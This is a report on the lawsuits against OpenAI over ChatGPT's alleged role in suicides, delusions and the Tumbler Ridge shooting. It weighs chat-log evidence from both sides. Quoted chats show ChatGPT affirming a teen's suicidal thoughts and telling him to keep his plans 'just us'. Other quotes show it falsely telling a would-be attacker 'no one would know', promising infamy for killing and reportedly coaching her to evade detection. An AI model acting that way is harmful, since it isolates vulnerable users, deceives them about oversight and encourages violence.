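# Lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and violence

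## Who is suing OpenAI, and over what

Since August 2025, families, survivors and US states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over suicides, delusions, killings and a school shooting. Most argue that ChatGPT's design, or the company's failure to act on warnings, helped cause the harm. OpenAI is fighting the suits.

The latest overall count, in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026), put the total at more than 50 on 4 September 2026. Plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints on 13 and 14 October alone, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists individually. By 1 December, 33 suits had joined a coordinated proceeding, California's grouping of similar state cases before one judge, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).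 Another 37 concern the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and nine come from US states. If none of these overlap, the total is near 80, though this figure is rough because the 33 comes from one unsigned local report. The total is also not a count of incidents, since nearly half of the suits arise from the Tumbler Ridge attack.

### Timeline

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first suit. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), has since brought several of the cases about violence. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, including by making emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

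The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) brought seven more suits in November 2025. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024, too early and despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Ortutay's *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025). The same two organisations had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old Florida boy. That case ended in a settlement, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), so there was no verdict for later plaintiffs to rely on.

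In 2026 the litigation spread to mass violence, state governments and medical advice. In late October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

| Date filed | Claimants | Court | Harm alleged | Source |
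|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide | Edelson PC |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven suits: four bereaved families and three survivors | Los Angeles and San Francisco superior courts | Four suicides; delusions in the survivors | Ortutay |
| December 2025 | Estate of Suzanne Adams, 83 | San Francisco Superior Court | Her killing by a son with paranoid delusions | Edelson PC |
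| 29 April 2026 | Seven suits by Tumbler Ridge families | US District Court, Northern District of California | Deaths and injuries in the shooting | Edelson PC |
| June 2026 | Florida | Florida state court | Concerns similar to those of the eight states below | Bernard and Hendrix |
| Early September 2026 | Thirty suits by Tumbler Ridge teachers and students who survived | California | Harm from the same shooting | Dupré |
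| 13 October 2026 | A mother and her two children, as a proposed class action | US District Court, Northern District of California | Collection of children's data | Bernard and Hendrix |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | A state court in each | False assurances of safety; misuse of children's data | Bernard and Hendrix |
| 14 October 2026 | The Habib family, Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and James Gates, in four suits | San Francisco Superior Court | A suicide at 15; two psychoses; a wife's alleged murder plot | Bernard and Hendrix |
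| Late October 2026 | Parents of a woman with epilepsy | California state court | Death after alleged medication advice | Law360 |

### Four kinds of suit

**Deaths by suicide.** Parents or spouses bring these suits, and the dead range from teenagers to a 48-year-old man. The suits typically allege that ChatGPT affirmed a user's suicidal thoughts, drew the user away from other people and failed to end the conversation when the danger was plain. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The youngest person who died was Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness.

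**Delusions and other psychological harm.** The users in these cases survived and can testify about their own state of mind. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario, says he used ChatGPT as an ordinary research tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions that harmed his finances and reputation. The claims overlap with those in the suicide cases, since the plaintiffs' lawyers listed "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight of the earliest suits, including the five over deaths.

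**Violence against others.** Most of these plaintiffs are suing over ChatGPT's conversations with someone else. Adams's estate says ChatGPT confirmed her son's belief that she was a threat to him, and it has sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. A woman suing as Jane Doe says her former partner used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports and harassed her with them. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, about a North Carolina woman, appears to describe the same case, so it is not counted separately. In addition to challenging ChatGPT's design, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of seeing the danger and keeping it from the police.

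**Consumer protection suits by governments.** Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company (Rinkerman, 2026). Eight states followed in October, accusing OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety in breach of state consumer law (*Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, The Express Tribune, 2026). These states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the filings, so the complaints reflect much less than eight separate investigations.

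A few suits, including the epilepsy case, fit none of these groups. In another, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice, mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The class action over children's data concerns privacy and overlaps with the states' privacy claims.

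### Which court has which case

Most of the private suits over suicide and delusion are part of the coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, in San Francisco Superior Court. Judge Stephen Murphy created the group on 3 February 2026 with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order covered twelve cases: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. They include the Raine suit, all seven suits from November 2025, and the Adams estate's suit, which is listed under First County Bank. The other three are *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*.

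The seven users in the November 2025 suits filed in California lived in six US states and Ontario, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*.

Coordination means one judge manages the exchange of documents, the questioning of witnesses and the arguments over shared legal points. The cases remain separate claims and can be tried separately. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the first eight suits all concerned GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to do so only once. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, both Edelson clients, opposed it.

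The group grew from 19 suits, when Lanier Law Firm published its undated notice *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, to 33 by the start of December, when Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing it. Tech Justice Law expected its October cases to join, and the Habib suit has joined. OpenAI argues in this proceeding that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families answer that OpenAI chose the features that hurt their relatives, and that those choices are product defects.

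The seven Tumbler Ridge suits from April and the class action over children's data are before the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. All 37 Tumbler Ridge suits were filed in California, according to a machine-written OECD summary, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting*.

Each of the nine states has sued in its own courts, so nine judges will apply their states' consumer laws to much the same accusations and may reach different conclusions.

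### Chatbots, flags and complaints

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer piece by piece, calculating which fragments of text are likely to follow OpenAI's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the part of the answer already written. Nobody at OpenAI writes the answer in advance. The choice of each fragment is partly random, so the same question can get a refusal in one conversation and a full reply in another. A chat log, the stored record of what a user typed and what ChatGPT answered, can therefore show what happened to one person but not how often the same thing happens to others.

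The model bases each answer on the text of the conversation so far, and does not normally learn anything during it. After several hundred messages about a secret discovery, or about the pointlessness of living, most of that text is about that subject. The software's memory feature also keeps details about a user and supplies them to the model in later chats, so a new chat is not always a fresh start. Users may want this for harmless reasons, such as not having to explain their job or allergies each time. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say the feature "stockpiled intimate personal details" and made users dependent. They say ChatGPT's humanlike manner and its availability at any hour also made users dependent.

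Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or at risk. It can arise from ordinary training, because developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. Someone drafting a cover letter might just get bad advice, but agreement may also strengthen a user's belief that his mother is plotting against him, as the Adams estate says happened.

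OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of a given risk, such as self-harm or violence. A high score can flag a message or account as possibly needing review. OpenAI staff read some of the flagged chats and can ban the account or pass the case up, and the company can decide to report the user to the police. A flag doesn't establish that a user is dangerous, since a crime novelist might trigger one. The classifiers might also miss someone who is planning an attack and is careful about what they write.

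Flagged accounts matter to these suits because they bear on what OpenAI knew. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that the company's system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. They say a safety team urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders refused and closed the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. Jane Doe alleges that a human reviewer restored her former partner's account after it was flagged over mass-casualty weapons.

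A complaint opens a lawsuit and states only what the plaintiff alleges. Lawyers write it to persuade, and they choose which lines of a long chat log to quote. The petition for coordination states as fact that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users." Judge Murphy granted the petition without deciding whether that was true, because he only had to decide whether the cases belonged together. Edelson also has a financial interest in the suits. It works for a share of what its clients recover, and it invites new clients on the same page where it describes its suits.

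The allegations may still be true, and some have support from outside the complaints. Dupré cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI staff debated whether to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Separate evidence is needed to show what the chats contained and how clear the threat in them was.

Four questions need evidence. The first is what ChatGPT said to these users, for which the chat logs are the most direct evidence. The second is what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o in general and about particular accounts, which outsiders have to piece together from flags, company documents and what people who worked there have said. The third is whether ChatGPT made a difference, which is harder to establish because some of the users were already unwell. The Adams estate itself describes her son as mentally unstable before he encountered GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025), whereas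 Brooks says he had no earlier mental illness. The fourth is whether OpenAI is legally liable. For the families, that depends largely on tying a particular injury to the company's conduct. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public, and they may be able to prove that without showing that ChatGPT caused any one death.

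## Chat logs in the suicide and delusion cases

Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from complaints, which are written by lawyers who want to win. Complaints resemble medical case reports, which describe one patient's history in detail because something about it was alarming. A case report can show that something happens, but it has no comparison group, and its author chose the case.

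### Adam Raine's conversations

Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) opened the Raine case. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which lists only Edelson's lawyers, replaced it two months later. *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amendment, dates it to 22 October and describes a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The amendment barely changed the account of the chats and mainly added material about the rules that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT.

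Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, Spanish and the California driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious and that he felt nothing about the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to talk more. His parents fault it for not suggesting a mental health professional. In December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch."

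The Raines allege that, starting in January 2025, ChatGPT also answered questions about suicide methods. It sometimes offered crisis resources first, and Adam got past some of its refusals by giving a false reason for asking. His parents say ChatGPT had suggested that reason.

By 10 March he was describing himself as possibly suicidal. ChatGPT responded fairly well that day. It called what he described active suicidal ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to." Over the next four weeks he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts, the first on 22 March and the last on 4 April. After the third, ChatGPT warned him that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave first-aid advice, but when he made light of his injuries, it moved on to his depression.

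The family's case relies heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to Adam about other people. On 24 March he asked whether anyone would notice an injury from his latest attempt, and ChatGPT suggested a way to cover it. He then wrote that he had tried to get his mother to see the injury, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. It offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to in real life, then added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

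According to the complaint, when he described his plans in April, ChatGPT praised the description in literary terms. On 10 April he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. Early the next morning he sent a photograph of what he had prepared and asked technical questions about it. ChatGPT answered them and invited him to talk about why he was asking. His mother found his body a few hours later.

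### The flags on his account

Edelson PC reports that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's account for self-harm content. The system's confidence score was above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025.

A confidence score estimates whether a message contains self-harm content, not the chance that the writer will die. Adam also discussed a novel about suicide with ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). Such chats may account for some of the flags. Even so, 23 messages are few enough for a person to review. ChatGPT's memory had also stored his age and his description of it as his "primary lifeline," and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

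The Raines say that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with their son Adam or started an emergency procedure. ChatGPT had no feature for alerting a parent until September 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls that include safety notifications.

OpenAI's classifier scored the final photograph 0% for self-harm risk. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI ignored a warning in the last hours, but it also suggests that the classifier scored the image without using the months of earlier messages that made its meaning plain. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI had the technology to assess whole conversations, and that doing so would have revealed textbook warning signs.

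The source of these numbers is uncertain. The lawyers present them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but where they give the figures, they do not explain how they got them. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with the logs could also have scored them after Adam's death, too late for the scores to warn anyone.

The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The ratio is weak evidence against ChatGPT, because ChatGPT tends to write longer messages than its users do, and every reply that mentioned suicide to discourage it would presumably add to the total.

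### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Adam had told ChatGPT about "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that this was over roughly nine months of use.

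OpenAI also accused Adam of breaking its terms of use. Gizmodo reports that the company alleged he used ChatGPT without parental permission, used it for self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for what ChatGPT wrote in Adam's final hours.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since OpenAI has not publicly called the quoted messages false. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context." The New York Times reported that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had already told staff that some of the responses Adam received showed "areas where our safeguards did not work as intended."

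The Raines' own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI cites that history as evidence that something else caused his death, while his parents believe that ChatGPT made an existing problem worse.

Both sides also agree that ChatGPT told him to get help, but they disagree about how many times it did and what that means. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a *Washington Post* analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 includes referrals to "trusted individuals" as well as crisis resources, which may explain the difference. The larger number doesn't obviously help the company, because it would mean that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger from a 16-year-old more than 100 times and still continued the conversations.

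Adam's parents say ChatGPT drew him away from them. OpenAI points to messages from his last weeks in which he described repeatedly turning to other people, some of whom he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both could be right, since a teenager can try to reach his mother on the same day that a chatbot advises him against it. Both accounts rely on Adam's own messages for what happened outside the chats.

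The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT contributed to his death and whether his breach of the terms moves responsibility from the company to him. The courts will have to decide the second question. A full transcript would help with the first, and OpenAI gave the court one under seal. By 17 December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of it sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Outsiders can't judge either side's choice of excerpts without the full transcript.

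### The seven suits of November 2025

These suits share lawyers and an argument about GPT-4o, but the users' stories differ a good deal.

Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, died in July 2025 at 23. According to PolitiFact, his family says he first used ChatGPT for recipes and coursework, and that the exchanges became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He and the chatbot eventually told each other "I love you." The suit over his death is mainly about his attachment to the chatbot.

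Amaurie Lacey, 17, was the only minor in the group. According to Ortutay, his family allege that he turned to ChatGPT for help and that it caused addiction and depression before giving him information about a suicide method. The claim that ChatGPT caused his depression goes further than the Raines' claim and would be hard to prove from a chat log alone.

The other two who died were Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The three survivors are Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden. Brooks's account is distinctive because it describes a long uneventful period before a change that he says came without warning. If his chat log matches this account, it allows a rough comparison of the same man using the same product before and after the change. It would still not show whether the software changed or something in his life did.

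A suit outside this group, over the death of Austin Gordon, offers a clearer comparison of the same sort. 404 Media reports that on Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT he loved it, just to see how it would answer, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." When he told it the same thing in 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, it replied, "I love you too." The new model is a plausible explanation, but by then Gordon also had a longer history with ChatGPT, and its replies vary by chance. Two replies aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference. Later in the log, ChatGPT told him, "Keep coming back here when you need."

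### The suits of 2026

The Canadian mother who sued OpenAI and Altman in June alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) groups the case with others accusing the company of failing to deal with dangerous conversations. The daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Her chat log, like the one in the Raine case, therefore runs close to the death and is more informative about her state of mind than a log that ended weeks earlier.

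A disabled man with bipolar disorder sued in July, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged manic thinking and behaviour that led to a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes what appears to be the same suit and adds that he had shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. Many of the other plaintiffs stress that the user had been healthy, but this plaintiff says he was already ill and that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards for someone like him.

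Reports disagree about who filed the private suits of 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix attribute four to Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel. Tech Justice Law's own announcement lists three: Habib, filed with the Social Media Victims Law Center, and Hill and Works, both filed with the law firm McKool Smith. It does not mention the fourth, Gates. Tech Justice Law is the better authority on its own filings, so another firm probably brought the Gates suit.

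The Habib complaint makes the unusual claim that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. Adam Raine, by contrast, brought his despair to ChatGPT. Mathias's family describe a 15-year-old at the top of his class who hiked, painted and made films, and they say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That finding is some evidence for their account, but it is no substitute for a psychiatric history, and the family's lawyers reported it. His chat log could settle whether ChatGPT raised the subject first. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, which would mean Mathias used ChatGPT far less than Adam did.

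Mariah Hill and Garrett Works both say that ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis over several months, and both are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Works wanted a reliable source of information, so his case, like Brooks's, began with ordinary use of the product. James Gates is suing over his wife's chats, not his own, so his evidence belongs with the violence cases.

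### Patterns across the complaints

The table groups the allegations by type. It gives a minimum count for each type, because press accounts and announcements leave out most of what a complaint contains.

| Allegation | Suits known to make it | What the plaintiffs describe |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from family | Raine | Advice against confiding in his mother; a request to keep his plans out of others' sight |
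| Emotional dependence | Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Gordon, Habib, Hill, Works | Declarations of love, invitations to return, compulsive use |
| Encouragement of despair or suicide | Raine, Lacey, Habib, the Canadian mother, the man with bipolar disorder | Approval of suicidal thoughts or, in Habib, their introduction |
| Encouragement of delusions | Brooks, Hill, Works, the man with bipolar disorder | Agreement with false beliefs over weeks or months |
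| Crisis messages followed by more engagement | Raine | Suggestions to seek help, then further answers in the same conversation |
| Worsening over time | Raine, Shamblin, Brooks, Gordon | Safer or cooler replies early on, riskier or more intimate ones later |

The similarities between the complaints are much weaker evidence than they would be if each case had been investigated independently. Tech Justice Law helped bring at least 11 of the suits, counting the original Raine complaint, seven from November 2025 and three from October 2026. Its lawyers had a theory of how ChatGPT harms people before most of these clients came to them, and would naturally search a new client's log for passages that fit it.

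Statements from OpenAI support two of the patterns. A member of its safety team told The New York Times that an earlier version of the chatbot gave a crisis hotline and otherwise refused to engage. Experts then advised the company that continued dialogue might support people better, and users found the abrupt cut-off jarring. OpenAI deliberately chose a middle course, in which ChatGPT shares resources and keeps talking. The Raines' complaint is about what the rest of the conversation contained.

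OpenAI has also conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions." This is better evidence than the complaints because the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem. But the concession doesn't cover everything in the table's last row. Shamblin's family blame a new model, and Brooks describes a change after two years of use. Either change could occur even if safeguards held up within a single long chat. The concession may not apply to Habib if there really were only a few conversations, unless each one was very long.

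### What a chat log can and cannot prove

A chat log is good evidence that an exchange took place. The software records the exchange as it happens, and OpenAI keeps its own copy, so it could quickly expose a lawyer who invented a quotation. A single genuine log is also enough to show that a failure is possible. The logs in the Raine case show that ChatGPT's safeguards in early 2025 did not always stop it from helping a 16-year-old who had said he was suicidal.

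Logs can sometimes show that a user acted on an answer. In a message on 22 March, just after his first suicide attempt, Adam referred to something ChatGPT had told him. The message is stronger evidence of a link between the chatbot's words and his conduct than the fact that he used ChatGPT and later died.

These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT harms its users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. In a population that size, some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The number of suits could also greatly understate the harm. Adam's father found the chats only because he searched his son's phone, and other families may never look. People who felt better after talking to ChatGPT have no reason to sue, so their logs do not appear in court files.

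Lawyers then choose among the families who do come forward. A case is simpler when the client has no psychiatric history, because the defence can't attribute the harm to an earlier illness. That may be one reason so many complaints allege that ChatGPT made healthy people ill. The complaints don't show that healthy people are at greatest risk.

The lawyers also select what to quote within each log. The Raine complaint quotes several messages in which Adam announced that he was about to end his life, but it quotes none of the replies, summarising them as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" followed by continued engagement. In another exchange, the lawyers summarise ChatGPT's initial resistance in a short bracketed note, then quote the harmful answer that came next. Their introduction also cuts off one of the last replies before a qualification that appears in the fuller version later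 in the complaint. The harmful messages are still real, but these choices make it hard to judge how typical they were of what Adam read each day.

OpenAI's selection needs the same caution. A count of more than 100 referrals does not show their wording or timing, or what ChatGPT wrote immediately afterwards. The company's request that the public reserve judgment, because many circumstances are "often not reflected in the initial filings," is fair, but it also applies to the company's own summary.

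The largest gap in the chat logs is the user's life offline. The New York Times interviewed Adam's family and friends and learned of several things that could have weighed on him. He had lost his place on the basketball team, and a bowel illness had pushed him into online schooling, which left him more isolated. He was also taking medication. But his grades had improved, he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and he was looking forward to returning to school. "It's rarely one thing," said Jonathan Singer, an expert in suicide prevention at Loyola University Chicago. Medical records, school records and testimony from people who knew him could fill in some of this. In the delusion suits, the survivors can also be questioned, although someone who has been psychotic may not remember the period reliably.

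The Raines' lawyers say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, with a tenfold rise in messages containing self-harm language. They link the increase to a change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's rules in February. The timing doesn't prove that link, because a teenager who was getting worse for other reasons might also have talked to a chatbot more, and about darker things. It could also be that the chats made him worse and that he chatted more as he got worse.

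It is even harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Adam's parents believe he would be alive, though troubled and in need of help. Laura Reiley is less certain about her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, a former health policy analyst who died at 29. Reiley knew that Sophie was anxious and sleeping badly, but Sophie told only ChatGPT how bad things were, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Reiley told WKBW that the family can't know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person without the chatbot. Her log can't settle this either, because it records only the conversations she did have.

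## Chat logs in the violence cases

In the suits over violence, the chat log belongs to the attacker, and the plaintiffs are the attacker's victims or their relatives. Adam Raine's father could search his son's phone, but most of these plaintiffs had no such access and depended on reporters, OpenAI or a judge to learn what the chats contained. The fullest public record comes from the Tumbler Ridge case.

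### The attack in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and wounded 27 people before killing herself. These figures come from *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The five students were 12 or 13, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026).

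OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the shooting and decided not to tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

### Van Rootselaar's conversations

Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia filed amended complaints on 8 December 2026 that quote the chats at length. Lawyers chose the quotations, as they did in the Raine case. But British Columbia attached the complete logs as an exhibit, so OpenAI and the judge can check every quoted line against them.

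ABC News reports that, according to the plaintiffs, Van Rootselaar had been discussing violent fantasies with ChatGPT for over a year by the time of the attack. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 she told it that she thought about harming people and found it satisfying to imagine herself as an attacker. ChatGPT answered that dark thoughts without any intent to act on them were more common than people realised. That would be reasonable to tell many users, because unwanted violent thoughts are common and often frighten the people who have them. Van Rootselaar replied that she enjoyed hers, and added, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't."

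In another exchange she told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and talked about carrying out real violence. It replied that she had "bridged fantasy and reality" and called this dangerous. The plaintiffs treat the reply as an acknowledgement of the threat. The reply suggests that the danger in her messages was plain enough for software to describe. It does not prove what OpenAI knew, because a language model can produce such a sentence without anyone at the company being aware of it.

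Van Rootselaar also wrote that she was going to attack a shopping mall and asked what would stop her. ChatGPT told her it was taking this seriously, then added, "I'm not calling the cops." When she pointed out that a bot couldn't call them anyway, it agreed and wrote, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was false, since OpenAI's classifiers score users' messages and its staff read some of the chats they flag. School counsellors, by contrast, usually warn students that they can't keep a threat to other people secret.

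Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT how people online would see her after a mass shooting. One of these chats took place about six months before the attack, after OpenAI had banned her first account. ChatGPT wrote an invented news story and an encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill, according to ABC News. It also told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed a certain number of people. If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT encouraged her in the ordinary sense of the word, since it described a reward for killing to someone who had said she wanted to kill.

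The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT gave her practical advice about weapons and about causing more deaths, and that it coached her on avoiding detection after she mentioned the ban. On the day of the attack, she used a chat with the words "School Shooting" in its title. ChatGPT answered with general information about such attacks, and the plaintiffs say this was its last message to her. ChatGPT normally generates chat titles from what the user has typed, so it may have correctly labelled the subject of this chat and still answered.

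### How the chats became public

The magazine *Mother Jones* published the first long account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in September 2026. It did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’*, 2026). The same week, British Columbia announced its own suit against OpenAI. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said the company had refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Mark Follman, who wrote the magazine's report, was also still seeking answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). The Canadian news site The Tyee ran his work in early November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), and *Mother Jones* published a second report that month.

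OpenAI and Sam Altman asked the federal court in San Francisco to keep the chats secret. They cited the continuing Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that limits the disclosure of people's electronic messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley also found OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

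The order allowed the parties to black out references to other people and guidance on making weapons. It left open what happens to the complete logs. The two sides had two weeks to propose which parts should stay sealed, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the order and of TechCrunch's reporting.

The December filings support much of what *Mother Jones* had reported from unnamed sources, including the help with weapons and avoiding detection. This is good evidence that the messages exist, but the magazine and the lawyers were presumably describing the same logs, so their accounts aren't independent.

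### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI called the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it was committed to working with governments and the police. In April it had announced changes to how it assesses possible threats of violence and detects people who return after a ban.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer in its motion to dismiss the suits. It had filed the motion weeks earlier, and a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Much of the motion concerns whether the law required OpenAI to warn anyone, but the company also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

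These numbers weaken the broadest version of the plaintiffs' case. One of the April complaints, filed for a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, alleges that GPT-4o was "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts," according to Michigan Public (2026). The 1,800 refusals to one user are inconsistent with a product built only to do that.

But the refusals don't rebut the narrower claim that ChatGPT helped her when it did not refuse. OpenAI's count also comes without the total number of dangerous prompts she sent. The 1,800 refusals would be 90% of 2,000 such prompts but only 9% of 20,000. Over a year, they average about five a day, so the plaintiffs can use the figure against OpenAI, much as the Raines can use its count of referrals.

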